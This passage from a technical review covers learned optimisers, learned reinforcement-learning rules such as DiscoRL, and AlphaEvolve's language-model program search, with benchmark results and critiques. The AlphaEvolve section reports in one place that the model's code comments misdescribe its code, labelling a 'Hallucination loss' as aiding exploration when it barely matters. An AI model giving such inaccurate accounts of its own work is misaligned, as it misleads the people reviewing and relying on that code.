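The second tool describes how the memory changes. With no gradient coming in, the memory usually settles at a fixed point. Near that point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, and its behaviour splits into separate directions. If $v_j$ is the memory's distance from the fixed point along direction $j$, then

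$$v_j^{\,t+1} \approx \beta_j v_j^{\,t} + \alpha_j g_t$$

This is the momentum equation with a separate $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ for each direction. The $\beta_j$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the memory changes near the fixed point, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues could calculate them from the trained network.

In one optimiser trained on linear regression, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. Its two constants matched the best momentum settings for this task, which can be derived on paper. When the researchers kept only that direction, the result behaved almost exactly like the full network. With further training, the optimiser eventually surpassed momentum.

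They also found two other familiar techniques, clipping and learning-rate schedules. The graphs flattened at large gradients, which is a soft form of clipping, and the optimiser for the curved valley used this far more than the one for linear regression. Two of the optimisers had a learning-rate schedule. When they received only zeros, their memory drifted along a fixed path and the slope of the graph rose and then fell, which is the same warm-up and decay that engineers write into training runs by hand.

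The less familiar mechanisms were harder to classify:

- The optimisers took smaller steps after a series of large gradients. RMSProp does this with the same kind of division as AdamW. In the learned optimisers for the first three tasks, sustained large gradients pulled the memory towards a different resting place, where the graph was less steep.
- The digit optimiser used smaller step sizes for biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs) than for other weights, and larger ones in later layers. It had no input saying which layer a weight belonged to. It may have used differences in gradient size, but the evidence is only a correlation.
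- The digit optimiser's graph turned back at its ends, so a very large gradient moved the weight less than a fairly large one. This happened with several random seeds, and the researchers could not find a purpose for it.

The first of these produces a known effect in a new way. The third looks most like a new component, although statisticians have used curves of this shape since the 1970s to keep extreme data points from distorting an estimate. Nobody has shown that the curve helps on other tasks.

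These rediscoveries are impressive because people had supplied only the gradient and a network with memory, not the techniques or the operations for building them. But the graph was designed to show slopes, shifts and flattening, which are signs of known methods, so a mechanism that shows up differently would be easy to miss. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the parts work together. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, still described the inner workings of such networks as not fully understood.

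### Rules shaped by their training tasks

A learned optimiser adapts to whatever the outer loop measures. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) compares an optimiser selected for low training loss with one selected for low loss on validation data, which the model does not train on. The first reduced training loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data. The second did well on both.

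In 2020, Metz and colleagues trained an optimiser, also on validation loss, that acted as if there were a penalty for large weights, although nobody had specified one. They tested it on the function $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2$, which has its minimum wherever $x = y$. Adam went to the nearest such point, while the learned optimiser drifted along the line towards (0, 0). Penalties for large weights often help models do well on new data.

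The choice of training tasks matters just as much. *Learn2Hop* (2021) uses learned optimisers to find low-energy arrangements of atoms. An optimiser trained on a simple model of the forces between atoms also worked on silicon, where it beat Adam. One trained on silicon found very poor arrangements under the simple model, probably because only the silicon simulations wrapped around at the edges.

One remedy is to train on more tasks. The 2020 optimiser was trained on around 6,000, and it did better on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew.

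### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used this approach at a much larger scale, training for about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times the chip time of the Lion search. A generator produced the training tasks by combining model types, datasets, sizes and activation functions. The models included image classifiers, small language models, image generators and other learned optimisers.

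For each weight matrix or other array in the model, VeLO uses an LSTM with 512 units to produce the weights of a tiny network. The LSTM takes as input summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The tiny network, which has only four units per layer, calculates the change for each individual weight. The LSTM needs more computation than the tiny network, but it runs only once per array rather than once per weight.

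VeLO's designers gave it inputs beyond the gradient, including running averages of the gradient over three timescales and of the squared gradient, so it already had momentum and the main ingredient of Adam. But it learned its own schedule, with a rapid warm-up and a gradual decay. Its step sizes also differed by a factor of up to a million between arrays, and none of the hand-written rules tested alongside it produced such a wide spread.

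On all 83 small test tasks, VeLO reached a given loss in fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. With a single run per task, it beat the best of 1,000 settings for NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, on over 85% of the tasks. It also matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry body that runs machine-learning benchmarks.

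These test tasks resembled the training tasks, apart from the MLCommons ones, which were much larger. Metz and colleagues also reported where VeLO failed:

- It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than Adafactor with no tuning, even though VeLO used four times as much data per step. Few of its training tasks were even a twentieth of the 500-million size.
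- It became unreliable on runs of more than 200,000 steps, the longest it had practised. On a model that predicts the properties of crystals, it was far ahead of the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and also worse than its own shorter runs.
- It struggled to continue training a model that was already partly trained, since every practice run had started from random weights.
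- It did poorly at reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

VeLO takes 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent, but this adds little to the training of a large model, because updating the weights is a small part of the computation. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2% to the computation needed to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters.

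### Independent tests and cheaper successors

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks against five hand-written optimisers with default settings. VeLO's main advantage is that it needs no tuning, so it should have easily beaten untuned optimisers. It had the lowest training loss on a task about molecules. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for NAdamW, but its loss on unseen images was the lowest of the six. No optimiser was consistently best, and VeLO was not faster overall.

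Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to specify how many steps the run will take, and this number affects the result. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when the number was set to 75% of the full run's steps. On another, it did so only when the number was set to 100%. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO looked better in its developers' tests partly because those tasks were closer to the ones it was trained on.

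*Celo* (2025) aimed to train versatile optimisers with much less computation than VeLO. Its successor, *Celo2* (2026), reports training one in only 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with almost 3 million chip-hours (4,000 TPU-months) for VeLO. The resulting optimiser still trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters stably and beat both well-tuned AdamW and VeLO, although the model was a million times larger than the optimiser's own training tasks.

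*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved Celo2 further with a training method called ELO. The optimisers were trained on four tiny image tasks, using a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The improved version was substantially better than the original at training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but Muon reached the lowest loss. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps and then worked on language tasks lasting 100,000 steps. This optimiser also beat Adam at training a small vision transformer.

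These results could be reconciled with VeLO's lesson that a learned rule is only as general as its training tasks. *Celo2* credits its success partly to a simple architecture that normalises, or rescales, its values. If this keeps the network's inputs in about the same range for large and small models, a large model differs less from the training tasks than its size suggests. The lesson would then still hold, with similarity judged by the optimiser's inputs rather than by model size, but people designed the normalisation that makes those inputs similar. The evidence stops at 1.3 billion parameters and comes mostly from the optimisers' own developers. *Celo2* acknowledges that learned optimisers have seen little practical use.

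### Optimisers that train optimisers

A learned optimiser is a neural network, so another learned optimiser can in principle train it. If the result is better at training networks, including optimisers, it could then train an even better optimiser, and so on. Luke Metz and his co-workers at Google tried this three times.

In 2020, Metz and colleagues used their finished optimiser instead of Adam in the outer loop to train new optimisers from random weights. For the first 10,000 outer steps, the new optimisers improved about as quickly as they did with Adam. None of the original optimiser's 6,000 training tasks had involved training an optimiser, so it had generalised to a new kind of task. Performance got worse after 10,000 steps, and the experiment did not produce a better successor. The original optimiser had been trained on runs of 10,000 steps, and the researchers suggested that it needed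 training on longer ones.

In the second attempt, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) removed Adam and every other hand-written optimiser from the process. The researchers gave ten optimisers random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system tested two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that was training it. Occasionally, it also randomly changed which optimiser trained which.

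At first the optimisers improved slowly or diverged, meaning their losses grew out of control. After several days they matched Adam with one step size for all tasks. As they got better at training models, they got better at training each other, and progress sped up. By the end of the ten-day run, on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they beat Adam with its step size tuned for each task.

This feedback loop was real but narrow. Metz and colleagues report the win over tuned Adam only on the training tasks. They also didn't compare the loop with an equally long run that used Adam in the outer loop, so it isn't clear how much time the self-training saved. People supplied the architecture, the tasks and the selection procedure, and the loop could not change any of them. A better outer optimiser could find good values of $\phi$ sooner, but it could not widen the range of rules that $\phi$ can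 express.

The third attempt used VeLO, whose training tasks did include training other optimisers. On small problems with noisy gradient estimates from evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third. With exact gradients it matched or beat Adam in all five cases, though less stably. It also matched tuned Adam when training a simple optimiser on a mixture of four image tasks. When training an optimiser with VeLO's own two-level architecture on the same mixture, it diverged until Metz and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient estimates by using four times as much data per step, and it still performed worse than Adam.

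Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines to test whether VeLO could train a new copy of itself under the conditions of its original training. The new optimiser improved at first and matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks, but diverged after about 500 outer steps. When VeLO trained the older 2020 architecture in the same way, progress continued. They concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimiser was still too different from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

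## DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule learned from experience

A learned optimiser decides how to change a model's weights, but people still choose the loss that those changes should reduce. The choice is easy for labelled images, because the loss can compare each prediction with the correct label. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies correct answers, and the agent has to work out which of its actions led to a reward that may arrive hundreds of steps later. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, handles much of this problem with a neural network trained on the experience of many agents.

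### Policy, value and bootstrapping

Hand-designed rules usually rely on three building blocks. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "left 70%, right 30%" at a junction in a maze game. A value function predicts the reward still to come, such as "about 5 more points from this junction". Bootstrapping uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. For example, if the agent steps from the junction to a spot where it predicts 10 more points, it raises its estimate for the junction without waiting for the game to end.

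The standard form of bootstrapping is temporal-difference (TD) learning:

$$v(s_t) \leftarrow v(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $v(s_t)$ is the value of the current state, $r_t$ the reward, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 and a next state worth 10, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so a value of 5 rises to 5.5. The term in brackets is positive, which means the action turned out better than expected, so an actor-critic rule makes that action more likely. Zoph and Le's controller learned similarly, but used a running average in place of a value function.

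Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over loss functions written as graphs of operations. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, their search rediscovered TD learning. Starting from DQN, a well-known human design, it found two rules that resemble recent human fixes for overestimated values. But the agents already had a value function, so the search only had to find a way to train it.

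### Learned Policy Gradient and its unnamed predictions

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) does not give its agent a value function. The agent produces a policy and, for each state, a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no preassigned meaning. A second network, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), outputs target values for those numbers.

LPG works through 20 steps of play from last to first, so that later events can affect its treatment of earlier ones. At each step it receives the reward, the discount, whether the game has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$, which says how much to raise or lower the probability of that action, and a target $\hat y$ for the predictions. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

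$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\, g_\pi - \alpha_y\, g_y\big]$$

Here $g_\pi$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action, so the first term adjusts the policy. The vector $g_y$ is the gradient of the KL divergence between the predictions and their target, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Subtracting this gradient moves the predictions towards the target, at a rate set by $\alpha_y$.

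At the start, $y$ is useless, because it can help only once LPG both gives it informative targets and uses it to calculate $\hat\pi$. As with learned optimisers, the outer loop can gradually improve both the targets and the use of $y$, but training was still unstable. Oh and colleagues had to add penalties that kept the policy and predictions from becoming too certain and the updates from becoming too large, and to adjust the agents' step sizes automatically. Performance fell when they removed these aids one at a time.

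They trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. It beat A2C, a standard actor-critic rule, on most of them. They also trained a variant, LPG-V, with an ordinary value function instead of free predictions. LPG-V was much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. A value function gives one number per state and $y$ has 30, so LPG's advantage may come partly from predicting more numbers.

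To find out what $y$ contained, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to calculate each state's true value from $y$ alone, and tested it on ten new grids. At a discount of 0.995, which looks roughly 200 steps ahead, the network was almost as accurate as TD learning. It could also recover values at discounts down to 0.9, which looks about 10 steps ahead, whereas a single long-range value lacked the information to do this. LPG had therefore rediscovered the value function in a richer form that covers several time spans. It had also found a form of bootstrapping to keep the predictions up to date.

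The rule transferred surprisingly well. Although LPG was trained only on toy environments, agents that used it to learn Atari games from scratch exceeded human level on 14 of them. A2C was still better overall, but LPG did better on Atari when Oh and colleagues trained it on more toy environments, which suggested a way to improve it.

### How DiscoRL learns a rule

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to hundreds of agents playing much harder games. Their system repeats three steps.

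First, each agent plays in its own environment. It has a policy $\pi$ and two sets of predictions with no assigned meaning, $y$ for each state and $z$ for each action in a state.

Second, a network shared by all the agents, the meta-network, looks at a short stretch of each agent's play and produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. Each agent then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{k \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat k, k_\theta)\Big]$$

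where the sum runs over the policy and the two sets of predictions, and $D$ measures the distance between a target and the agent's current output. If the agent goes left with probability 0.6 and the target is 0.7, the update makes going left more likely. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ covers two further predictions whose meanings people chose.

Third, the outer loop changes the meta-network's weights $\eta$ so that agents trained by it earn more reward. It uses the meta-gradient

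$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

The first factor is the effect of the meta-network on the agent's weights, which the computer finds by backpropagating through a series of the agent's updates. The second is the effect of those weights on the agent's expected reward $J$. For example, if a small change to one meta-weight would have raised one of the agent's weights by 0.002, and each unit of that weight adds 50 points to the expected reward, then the change raises the expected reward by 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 points through that weight. The outer loop adds up these effects over all weights and agents.

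The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. After training it, Oh and colleagues freeze its weights and use it to train new agents from scratch.

### What people supplied

DiscoRL's free predictions can make it look as though the system started with almost nothing, but people fixed a good deal:

- The agent has two predictions with preset meanings. One is an action-value function $q$, the expected reward after each action. The other, $p$, predicts the agent's own policy after each action. According to Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, the targets for $q$ come from Retrace, a human-designed bootstrapping method.
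- The agent always learns by moving its outputs towards targets, and people chose the formula for the distance. A hand-written optimiser then turns the resulting gradient into changes in the weights.
- People designed the meta-network and chose its inputs, which are the agent's outputs, the rewards, and a signal that the game has ended. It has a memory that carries over from one update to the next throughout an agent's training.
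- People chose the environments, the reward that serves as evaluator, and the method for calculating the meta-gradient.

DiscoRL was given a value function and bootstrapping, while LPG had to discover both. DiscoRL is therefore a weaker test of whether a system can invent those two building blocks, but possibly a better test of whether it can go beyond them, because $q$ already predicts reward and $y$ and $z$ can represent something else.

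### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They trained another, Disco103, on the same games plus ProcGen, whose 16 games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives these results:

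| Benchmark | Rules trained on it | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Both | 13.86, above all published hand-designed rules | Similar |
| ProcGen | Disco103 | Above existing published methods | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (survival game) | Neither | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Neither | Third on the 2021 competition leaderboard | Better than Disco57 |
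| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Neither | Below Disco103 | Close to the best, MuZero |

The Atari score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The score is impressive, but the Disco57 rule was trained on those same games. New agents start with random weights, so they have no prior knowledge of the games, but the rule itself may suit Atari unusually well. NetHack is better evidence that the rule is general, because its screens and actions are very different from Atari's and the agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards.

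Disco103's results suggest, as LPG's did, that more varied environments produce a better rule. But Disco103 also used more agents than Disco57 (206 compared with 128) and nearly twice the computation (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 cores for 64 hours), so comparing the two rules cannot show how much of the gain came from variety. Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience.

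Discovering the DiscoRL rules took modest computation by the standards of this field. Disco103 took about 61,000 chip-hours, counting two cores per chip. That is somewhat less than the search that produced Lion and about a fiftieth of VeLO's training, though the chips were not all of the same generation. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly three ordinary training runs per game.

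### Are the learned predictions new?

The strongest claim to novelty concerns the predictions $y$ and $z$, which Oh and colleagues say capture "novel semantics", including upcoming large rewards and future policy entropy. Policy entropy measures how undecided the agent is. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* describes four pieces of evidence. The predictions often spike shortly before important events such as large rewards. They contain information about future entropy. They depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value function do. Disturbing later predictions strongly changes the targets for earlier ones, so the rule bootstraps from quantities that nobody defined.

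The last test is the most informative about how the rule works, because it measures the effect of a change. The other tests are correlational, so they show that the predictions contain information about rewards and entropy, but not that this information helps agents learn. A stronger test would be to remove, for example, only the information about entropy and see whether training got worse.

A prediction can also easily carry information that a value function lacks. A state that always leads to 10 points and a state with a one-in-ten chance of 100 points have the same value. Distributional reinforcement learning, developed years before DiscoRL, tells them apart by predicting the whole distribution of possible rewards. Soft actor-critic, a human design from 2018, includes future entropy in its value function. Since at least 2011, researchers have also trained "general value functions" to predict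 signals other than reward. The kinds of quantity that DiscoRL predicts therefore have precedents. The particular mixture and the way the rule uses it to set targets may be new, but nobody has described either precisely.

The analysis is difficult to repeat. According to Luo, the original researchers examined the predictions of Disco57, but Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) provides the weights of Disco103. The release includes code for training a new rule, but the only example environment is a simple game called Catch.

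### Tests of the released rule

Luo studied a different part of Disco103, the memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. He tested the rule on Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, and multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With its memory intact, the rule scored at least 0.8 at every factor (0 is random play and 1 is perfect). When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the rule reached 0.8 only at factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule cope with very small rewards.

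On a larger version of Catch, the normal rule reached 0.97 and the rule without memory 0.79. Freezing the memory after 400 updates gave 0.95, so most of the benefit came from something the memory acquired early, much like a setting that an engineer adjusts once. PopArt, a human-designed component, already handles reward scales by normalising them explicitly. In Luo's tests, it rescued A2C from very large rewards but not from very small ones. These results give the clearest account so far of what part of Disco103 does, but they concern the memory and not the predictions.

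Luo also found that an advantage that seems to come from a learning rule can come from the training setup around it. When he reversed the controls halfway through training, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN. But DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, most of which the reversal had made misleading. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and when Luo emptied DQN's store at the reversal, DQN did much better.

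These experiments do not replicate the published Atari scores. Luo tried the full Atari version of Pong, but all 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score. The budget was small and the network's first layer had stopped responding to the screen, so the failure is weak evidence against the rule. Disco103 was compared with OPEN, an optimiser learned for reinforcement learning, on two simplified Atari games. It often beat OPEN on one and usually lost to it on the other.

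Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on team tasks, which its training had not included. In the cooking game Overcooked, they compared it with MAPPO, a human-designed rule for teams. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained by Disco103 scored 9.96 and those trained by MAPPO scored 2.99. Training lowered both groups' scores with these partners, by about 3.4 and 9.8 points respectively, because the agents adapted to their own teammates. In a navigation task, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in short runs but slightly better when training lasted eight times as long. The two systems also had different networks and used old experience differently, so the rule may not account for the whole difference in results.

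These tests do show that other researchers can reuse Disco103 on tasks that had no part in selecting it. By that standard, the whole rule is a new component. But they reuse it as a file of weights, and nobody can yet extract the useful idea and put it into another algorithm.

### From learned weights to a formula

Researchers have extracted a formula from a simpler learned rule. PPO, a popular human-designed algorithm, discourages large changes to the policy with a "drift function". Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces this function with a small neural network. The network's inputs all derive from two quantities: how much the probability of an action has changed and how much better than expected the action was. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues analysed the trained network and wrote down a formula that behaves similarly, called Discovered Policy Optimisation. Anyone can use the formula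 without the network.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a study led by Alexander Goldie at Oxford, examined when this kind of translation works by comparing several ways of producing a learned rule. Black-box learning trains a neural network to act as the rule. Distillation then trains a second network to imitate the first, or searches for a formula that does so (symbolic distillation). A language model can also propose rules as code, starting from a human-designed rule and using feedback on how well each proposal performs.

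| Method | Extra training runs in the environments | Readability | Ability to handle many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Many | Poor | Best |
| Distillation into a same-sized network | None | Poor | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium | Poor |
| Proposals by a language model | Few | Good | Medium |

For LPO's task, the language model's rules did worst on the environments used for selection and best on new ones. Goldie and his co-authors think the rules generalised well because they were close to PPO, their starting point. For OPEN, which has about 20 inputs, the language model failed completely with the version that has no memory. With the version that has memory, its best rule beat the black-box optimiser on new environments, but that rule was very similar to Adam and used a step size tuned for each environment. The researchers trained each rule only once, so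 the exact rankings could change. A larger set of tests may help. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates algorithm-discovery tasks in fields ranging from reinforcement learning to language modelling.

In this comparison, the methods that produced readable rules worked best close to existing human designs. LPG illustrates why it is hard to move further from those designs. Symbolic distillation would have needed to find a formula in about 380 variables (19 inputs at each of 20 steps), so the researchers did not attempt it. They also did not try the language model on LPG, because its search starts from a known algorithm and they found no practical one with predictions like LPG's. Disco103 would be harder still, because its learned predictions contain 600 numbers, according to Luo, which would add 12,000 variables over 20 steps.

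## AlphaEvolve and language models that propose programs

AutoML-Zero altered its programs at random, and nearly all the changes were useless. A language model trained on human-written code can propose the kind of change a programmer would try, so a search can start from existing software and rewrite whole blocks at once.

Using a language model to propose programs makes it much harder to list what people supplied. The primitives are an ordinary programming language and its libraries, which include ready-made network layers and optimisers. The model also uses whatever it learned from human code and papers during training. A clever technique it proposes may be new or may come from that training data, and the model usually gives no source.

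*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its system with a small image classifier. The language model adds layers to the network and replaces its optimiser, Adam, with AdamW, on the grounds that AdamW "is generally a better choice". It evidently learned this preference from people. Copying is easier to rule out when a result is better than any published one, since it is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

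### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three values per coordinate such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, a FunSearch program built a set of 512 points, while the previous best was 496. The search needed millions of samples from a fairly small language model, and larger models did not help.

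AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that the search may change, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The user can also add instructions, equations or research papers. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with other good programs to serve as inspiration.
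2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's background material.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and the text to replace it with.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and stores it in the database with its scores.

In the third step, Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produces many suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and run the harder ones only on programs that pass. The database keeps good programs of different kinds, so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. The language models can also suggest instructions for future prompts. The system evolves these instructions in a second database, so it can change one part of its own search method.

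Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, with only three runs per setting. Performance dropped each time, including when they kept showing the model the original program instead of later improvements. The drop when they used only a small model suggests that AlphaEvolve relies partly on what its models know, but stronger models also write more reliable code and use feedback better, and the test does not separate these explanations.

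### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again to each block multiplication, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

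Methods of this type share a common form. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and multiplies it by a weighted sum of entries from the second:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u_{ijr}\,a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k,l} v_{klr}\,b_{kl}\Big)$$

Each entry of the result is then a weighted sum of the products $m_r$. A method with 48 multiplications needs 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights that give the right answer for every pair of matrices. Mathematicians had worked with this formulation for decades.

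AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights. People supplied a problem description and a standard starting program, which began with random complex numbers and used Adam to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new program on several matrix sizes. It rounded the weights to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact, then scored the program by how few multiplications it needed and how often it reached that number.

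Novikov and colleagues publish one set of changes, which took 15 mutations. The evolved program uses AdamW, adds noise to the gradients, and limits large weights with a threshold that rises and falls in cycles. It also has a penalty that pushes the weights towards whole or half numbers, which the researchers had asked for in the prompt. Engineers had used similar techniques before.

The model's comments do not reliably describe what its code does. One addition, labelled "Hallucination loss", replaces some weights at random, supposedly to encourage exploration. But the program calculates its main error before it replaces the weights, so the replacements affect only two smaller penalties.

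The program is therefore a new arrangement of mostly familiar techniques, but it found a new method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve reached this result from a simple starting program. It improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes in total, though for some of them it did better when the researchers added their own ideas at the start. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976.

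### Why the earlier 46 was not the same result

Critics soon pointed out that people already had methods with 48 or fewer multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 relies on the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

This uses three multiplications instead of two, but $a_1a_2$ depends only on the row of the first matrix and $b_1b_2$ only on the column of the second, so both products can be reused. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two new multiplications, and each of the four rows and four columns needs two more, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46, and in 2019 Andreas Rosowski reached 46 without dividing by two.

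These methods are commutative, meaning they rely on $xy = yx$. The identity above works only if $b_2a_2$ equals $a_2b_2$, which is true of numbers, including complex ones, but usually false of matrices. A commutative method therefore can't multiply large matrices by treating their blocks as numbers. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can, because they never change the order of the factors in a product.

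Saving one multiplication is worthwhile because the method works on blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times over, so multiplying two such matrices takes $49^6$ multiplications with Strassen's method and $48^6$ with the new one, about 12% fewer. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the commutative methods in a footnote, but their abstract describes the result simply as multiplying two complex 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Waksman had done that with fewer 55 years earlier, using a commutative method. AlphaEvolve found the first non-commutative method with 48 multiplications for complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found one with 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

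In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. This was an improvement for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication normally takes at least three real ones. Their work is also evidence that other people can reuse what AlphaEvolve found.

### Scheduling, kernels and circuits at Google

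Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the evolved rule gives the machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the highest score wins. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, because it would soon run out of memory with processors still idle. The rule favours machines with plenty of room and balanced use. Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing clusters, already had separate scoring rules for these two preferences, so the formula looks like a new arrangement of known ideas. It still recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

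AlphaEvolve also improved a low-level program, called a kernel, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It evolved the rule for dividing a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days, compared with months for engineers.

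AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, but Google's other design tools found the same improvement independently. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a fast human-designed way to calculate attention, by 32%.

These changes make existing designs run more efficiently without giving Gemini a new kind of layer or training rule. The faster kernel does help train the models that AlphaEvolve depends on, but Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say each round of improvement takes months.

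### VAD-CFR and SHOR-PSRO

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to learning rules for games with hidden information, such as poker.

One family of rules is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. After each round, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each action and adds this to a running total, the action's regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it would choose the first action 75% of the time, the second 25%, and the third never. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

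The other family, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing population of strategies. A "meta-solver" chooses a mixture of them, each player learns a good reply to the others' mixture, and the replies join the population.

AlphaEvolve produced a new version of each. Every mechanism has a fairly close human precedent:

| New rule | Mechanism | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-CFR | Discounts old regrets more heavily when recent ones are volatile | Discounted CFR (2019) used a fixed schedule, and a 2024 version learned to adapt it |
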